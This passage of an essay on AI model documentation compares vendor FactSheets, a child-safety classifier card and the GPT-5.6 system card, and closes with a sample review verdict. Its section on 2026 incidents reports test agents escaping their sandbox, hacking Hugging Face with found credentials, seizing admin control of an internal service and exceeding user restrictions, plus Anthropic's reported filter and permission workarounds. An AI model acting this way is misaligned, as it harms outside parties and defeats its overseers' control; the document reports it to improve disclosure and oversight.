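Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots or other tests to judge quality. For example, if a vendor says it controls bias through human review, the buyer can ask what the reviewers do. One official recalled a vendor giving an honest, imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. Such conversations help the buyer, but residents affected by the product would still see only the public form.

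The vendors in the study were probably more open than most, because all of them had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme. The vendors interviewed were also small, with no more than 200 employees each, so the results do not measure what frontier developers tell their customers. The researchers suspect that the same pressures affect model cards and legally required reports, but they have not tested this.

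### A card with usable error figures

OpenAI's card for a child-safety tool is a useful contrast. On 16 November 2026, the company released a classifier that scores images by how likely they are to show child sexual abuse, so that human reviewers can prioritise them. According to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026), OpenAI developed it with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and is initially offering it free to selected organisations.

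In tests, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Human reviewers confirmed 72% of its alerts as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. If that rate held in practice, an organisation receiving 1,000 alerts a week could expect reviewers to reject about 280 and plan its staffing accordingly.

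The card also breaks down the errors by age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights a large racial gap. The main detection signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that such figures help organisations decide where to set the detection threshold and when to involve human reviewers. An organisation worried about missed images could have staff review lower-scoring images and accept more false alarms. OpenAI and its data suppliers also know which failure to investigate first.

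Both the FactSheets and this card are sellers' accounts of their own products. The card is more useful because it reports what OpenAI measured, on what kind of data, and for whom the tool worked badly. OpenAI also had an easier job than the developer of a general-purpose model, since the classifier does one narrow task.

The praise came eight days after the launch, so it concerns what users could do with the figures rather than what they had done. One of the reviewers, Margaret Mitchell, had led the original model card proposal. The tests used restricted material from past cases, which few outsiders could use to check the results.

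### What the reports said before the 2026 incidents

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of models led by Sol. The day before, agents taking a hacking test had got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet, as OpenAI later disclosed in its technical report on the Hugging Face hack. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

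The table compares the hack with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Subject | What OpenAI wrote in the card | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | In tests, Sol could find flaws and parts of attacks, but could not complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself | A Sol agent repeated an attack that another agent had already worked out, and ran code on a Hugging Face server |
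| Exceeding instructions | Sol did this more often than GPT-5.5, though rarely | Agents broke into other organisations' systems to solve their test tasks |
| Credentials | Sol had used stored credentials without the user's permission | Agents used other people's credentials that they had found on the internet |
| Models covered | Sol and two smaller models | An unreleased research model did most of the hacking |

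The card was a better guide to how the models behaved than to what OpenAI's agents could do together. The hack does not disprove the statement about Sol's hacking ability, because Sol had help and another model did most of the work. But a reader could not have inferred from that statement how much damage a group of agents could do when they shared methods.

OpenAI's warning about Sol proved accurate. The company had advised customers to supervise the model when using it as a coding agent, especially on long tasks. In *GPT-5.6*, a discussion of the card, thezvi noted the model's "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, gave a similar account of the hack in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), saying that the agent had cheated at its task rather than gone rogue.

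An adopter could therefore have used the card to limit what Sol was allowed to do. Hugging Face could not have protected itself this way, because the danger came from OpenAI's own tests, and mainly from a model that had no public report. OpenAI ran those tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It says the safeguards in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

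OpenAI had some warning before it published the card. In May, agents had used an internal service to leave messages for one another and had reached the internet. Staff traced a security alert on 27 June to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline, made changes and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, two days before the release.

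OpenAI lists six points in the card as most important, and none of them mentions these events. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how significant the events were, so the people writing the card may not have known about them. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The card also needed an update after the hack. On 3 August, OpenAI added prompt injection results to the web version of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* but left the opening statement about hacking ability unchanged. That statement may still be correct for Sol, but new customers would have learned from a note beside it that the model had since taken part in a real attack.

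Anthropic's reports raise a similar problem. In October 2026, the company disclosed further unintended conduct by its agents during testing and internal use. Its September card had already reported a sandbox escape, as well as workarounds of filters or permission checks in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases per million completions. Besides the rate, readers need to know how serious the worst cases were and whether they affected anyone outside the company.

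Release reports are a poor source of information about incidents, because testing and internal use start before release and often involve models other than the one being released. Reviewers should therefore ask for regular reports on incidents across the whole company.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. OpenAI then explained its part in stages, and security researchers and executives pressed for more details after the first brief disclosures, according to Fortune (2026). According to OpenAI (2026), its board-level Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. The full technical report appeared on 26 August. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but argued that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its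 models* (2026).

This explanation was detailed and much of it was unflattering. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and its own committee supervised the work. Regulators and courts can now question the account and impose consequences, which neither the victim nor the press could do alone.

### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned a few months after the hack. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted by Mint, he argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He called for AI companies to use more safety expertise from other fields, and for new science to ensure that stronger models behave safely when nobody is watching.

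OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch problems earlier in training. It also said that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the second claim, but one cancelled release does not show whether the company takes enough care with its other releases.

In the passages Mint quotes, Robinson criticizes how OpenAI works but does not accuse it of publishing false reports. A report can be accurate even if the work it describes was careless. He knew the process well, so his view deserves weight, but outsiders cannot check it against the documents he saw. A reviewer should record the resignation as a reason to ask OpenAI how much time its staff had to examine results before each launch, not as evidence that any particular test result was wrong.

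### Rewards and penalties for candour

Disclosure can improve a company's conduct even when no authority requires it. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation methods and 22 studies of how people used them. It found that writing documentation can inform outsiders, help teams work together, prompt staff to think about ethical problems and encourage better development practices. A manager who has to write down why a risk is acceptable may discover that the reason is weak. But the studies also found that staff often lacked the time and incentives to do this work properly.

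Published detail also lets outsiders find mistakes, as METR did in Anthropic's staff survey. Once one company publishes a figure, critics can ask its competitors for the same one. OpenAI's classifier card may have this effect, since Rodriguez and colleagues now want every provider of such tools to investigate similar gaps.

But the most candid company can also attract the most criticism. A newspaper can truthfully report that OpenAI's classifier misses more abuse of Black children than of others. A competitor that has published no figures avoids that story, even if its tool is worse. OpenAI's admission that its rules for GPT-5.3-Codex were ambiguous gave its critics some of their best evidence. Rodriguez and colleagues identify fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle to disclosure.

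A company can also publish a good card partly to help its reputation. The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI over alleged harm to users, including teenagers, the month before it released the classifier. That timing is a reason to check whether the card includes unflattering results, and it does include a very unflattering one.

Competition does not reliably improve disclosure. Tech Policy Press argued in April that developers of general-purpose machine learning tools had become more open because customers could choose among hundreds of models and favoured those with reliable information. The few suppliers of child-safety tools faced no such pressure. Yet the FactSheet vendors cited competition as a reason for withholding their methods. Competition probably encourages disclosure only when buyers can understand the figures and are willing to reject products without them.

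Reviewers can write in a way that penalises developers less for candour. If one developer reports a bad result and another reports nothing, the review should mention both facts together and not rank the second developer higher. It should also distinguish problems the developer disclosed from those outsiders had to discover.

### Flexible rules or fixed minimum standards

A law requiring every developer to publish the same information could reduce the disadvantage that candid developers face. The difficulty is deciding how precisely the law should define that information.

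Dean Ball, a policy analyst whose views Gallagher summarises, defends the loose wording of California's SB 53. He argues that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. The history of safety tests supports his argument, since models have reached the top score on several of them within a year or two. A law that named a particular test could soon require developers to publish a meaningless score. Developers might also stop at the legal minimum instead of looking for new dangers.

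Gallagher accepts that policymakers should probably not write the technical standards, but does not want AI companies to write their own either. Gallagher points to US financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop technical methods for achieving them. No such system exists yet, and the White House's March 2026 proposals include no federal minimum standards for safety frameworks.

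The FactSheets show that flexible questions can hide missing results. When the coalition asked vendors how well their products performed, most of those without results still wrote an answer. A more specific question would have made the missing number obvious. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying whether New York City's rules on automated hiring tools produce better answers, because those rules specify measures such as the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Buyers can compare this ratio across products, but it doesn't show whether a tool chose the best candidates.

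For frontier models, the best compromise is to specify what developers must explain and let them choose the tests. A rule could require every developer to state the version tested, the number of attempts, the threshold and when it was set, who approved the release, and why any listed harm was omitted. These requirements would remain useful when a test became too easy. An expert body could add more specific measures where the science is mature and remove them when they stop being useful.

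This would not satisfy Gallagher completely, because a developer could answer every question and still release a dangerous model. A minimum standard for safety would have to set how much risk is acceptable, as well as what developers must disclose. A standard for disclosure alone is easier to write now, and it would provide better evidence for writing a safety standard later.

### Writing a fair verdict

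A written verdict should let readers see what the reviewer found and what they can do about it. It should state:

- the model version, the documents reviewed and their dates
- for each serious harm, what the developer disclosed, how good the evidence is, and whether it supports the release
- which questions the reviewer could not answer, and whether the developer gave a good reason for withholding the information
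- who cannot act because of each important gap, and what information they need
- the developer's reply, and any problems it disclosed voluntarily
- what new evidence would change the verdict

The verdict should also keep "unsupported" apart from "unsafe". For the invented developer, it could read:

We reviewed the report and safety framework published on release day. The evidence on ransomware supports releasing the model. The filter cut successful attacks from 30% to 1%, and even the high estimate of 1.4 attacks a year is below the preset limit. This finding depends on the developer's estimate of 40 attempts a year, which its head of security disputed and no outsider has checked. The developer deserves credit for publishing the objection. We would change our finding if attempts passed 55 a year or if someone found a reliable way around the filter. The evidence does not support release with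 respect to stalking, which the developer admits it did not consider. Possible victims cannot tell how much the model would help someone find them, so the developer should test this and publish the result. We have not determined whether the model is safe overall.
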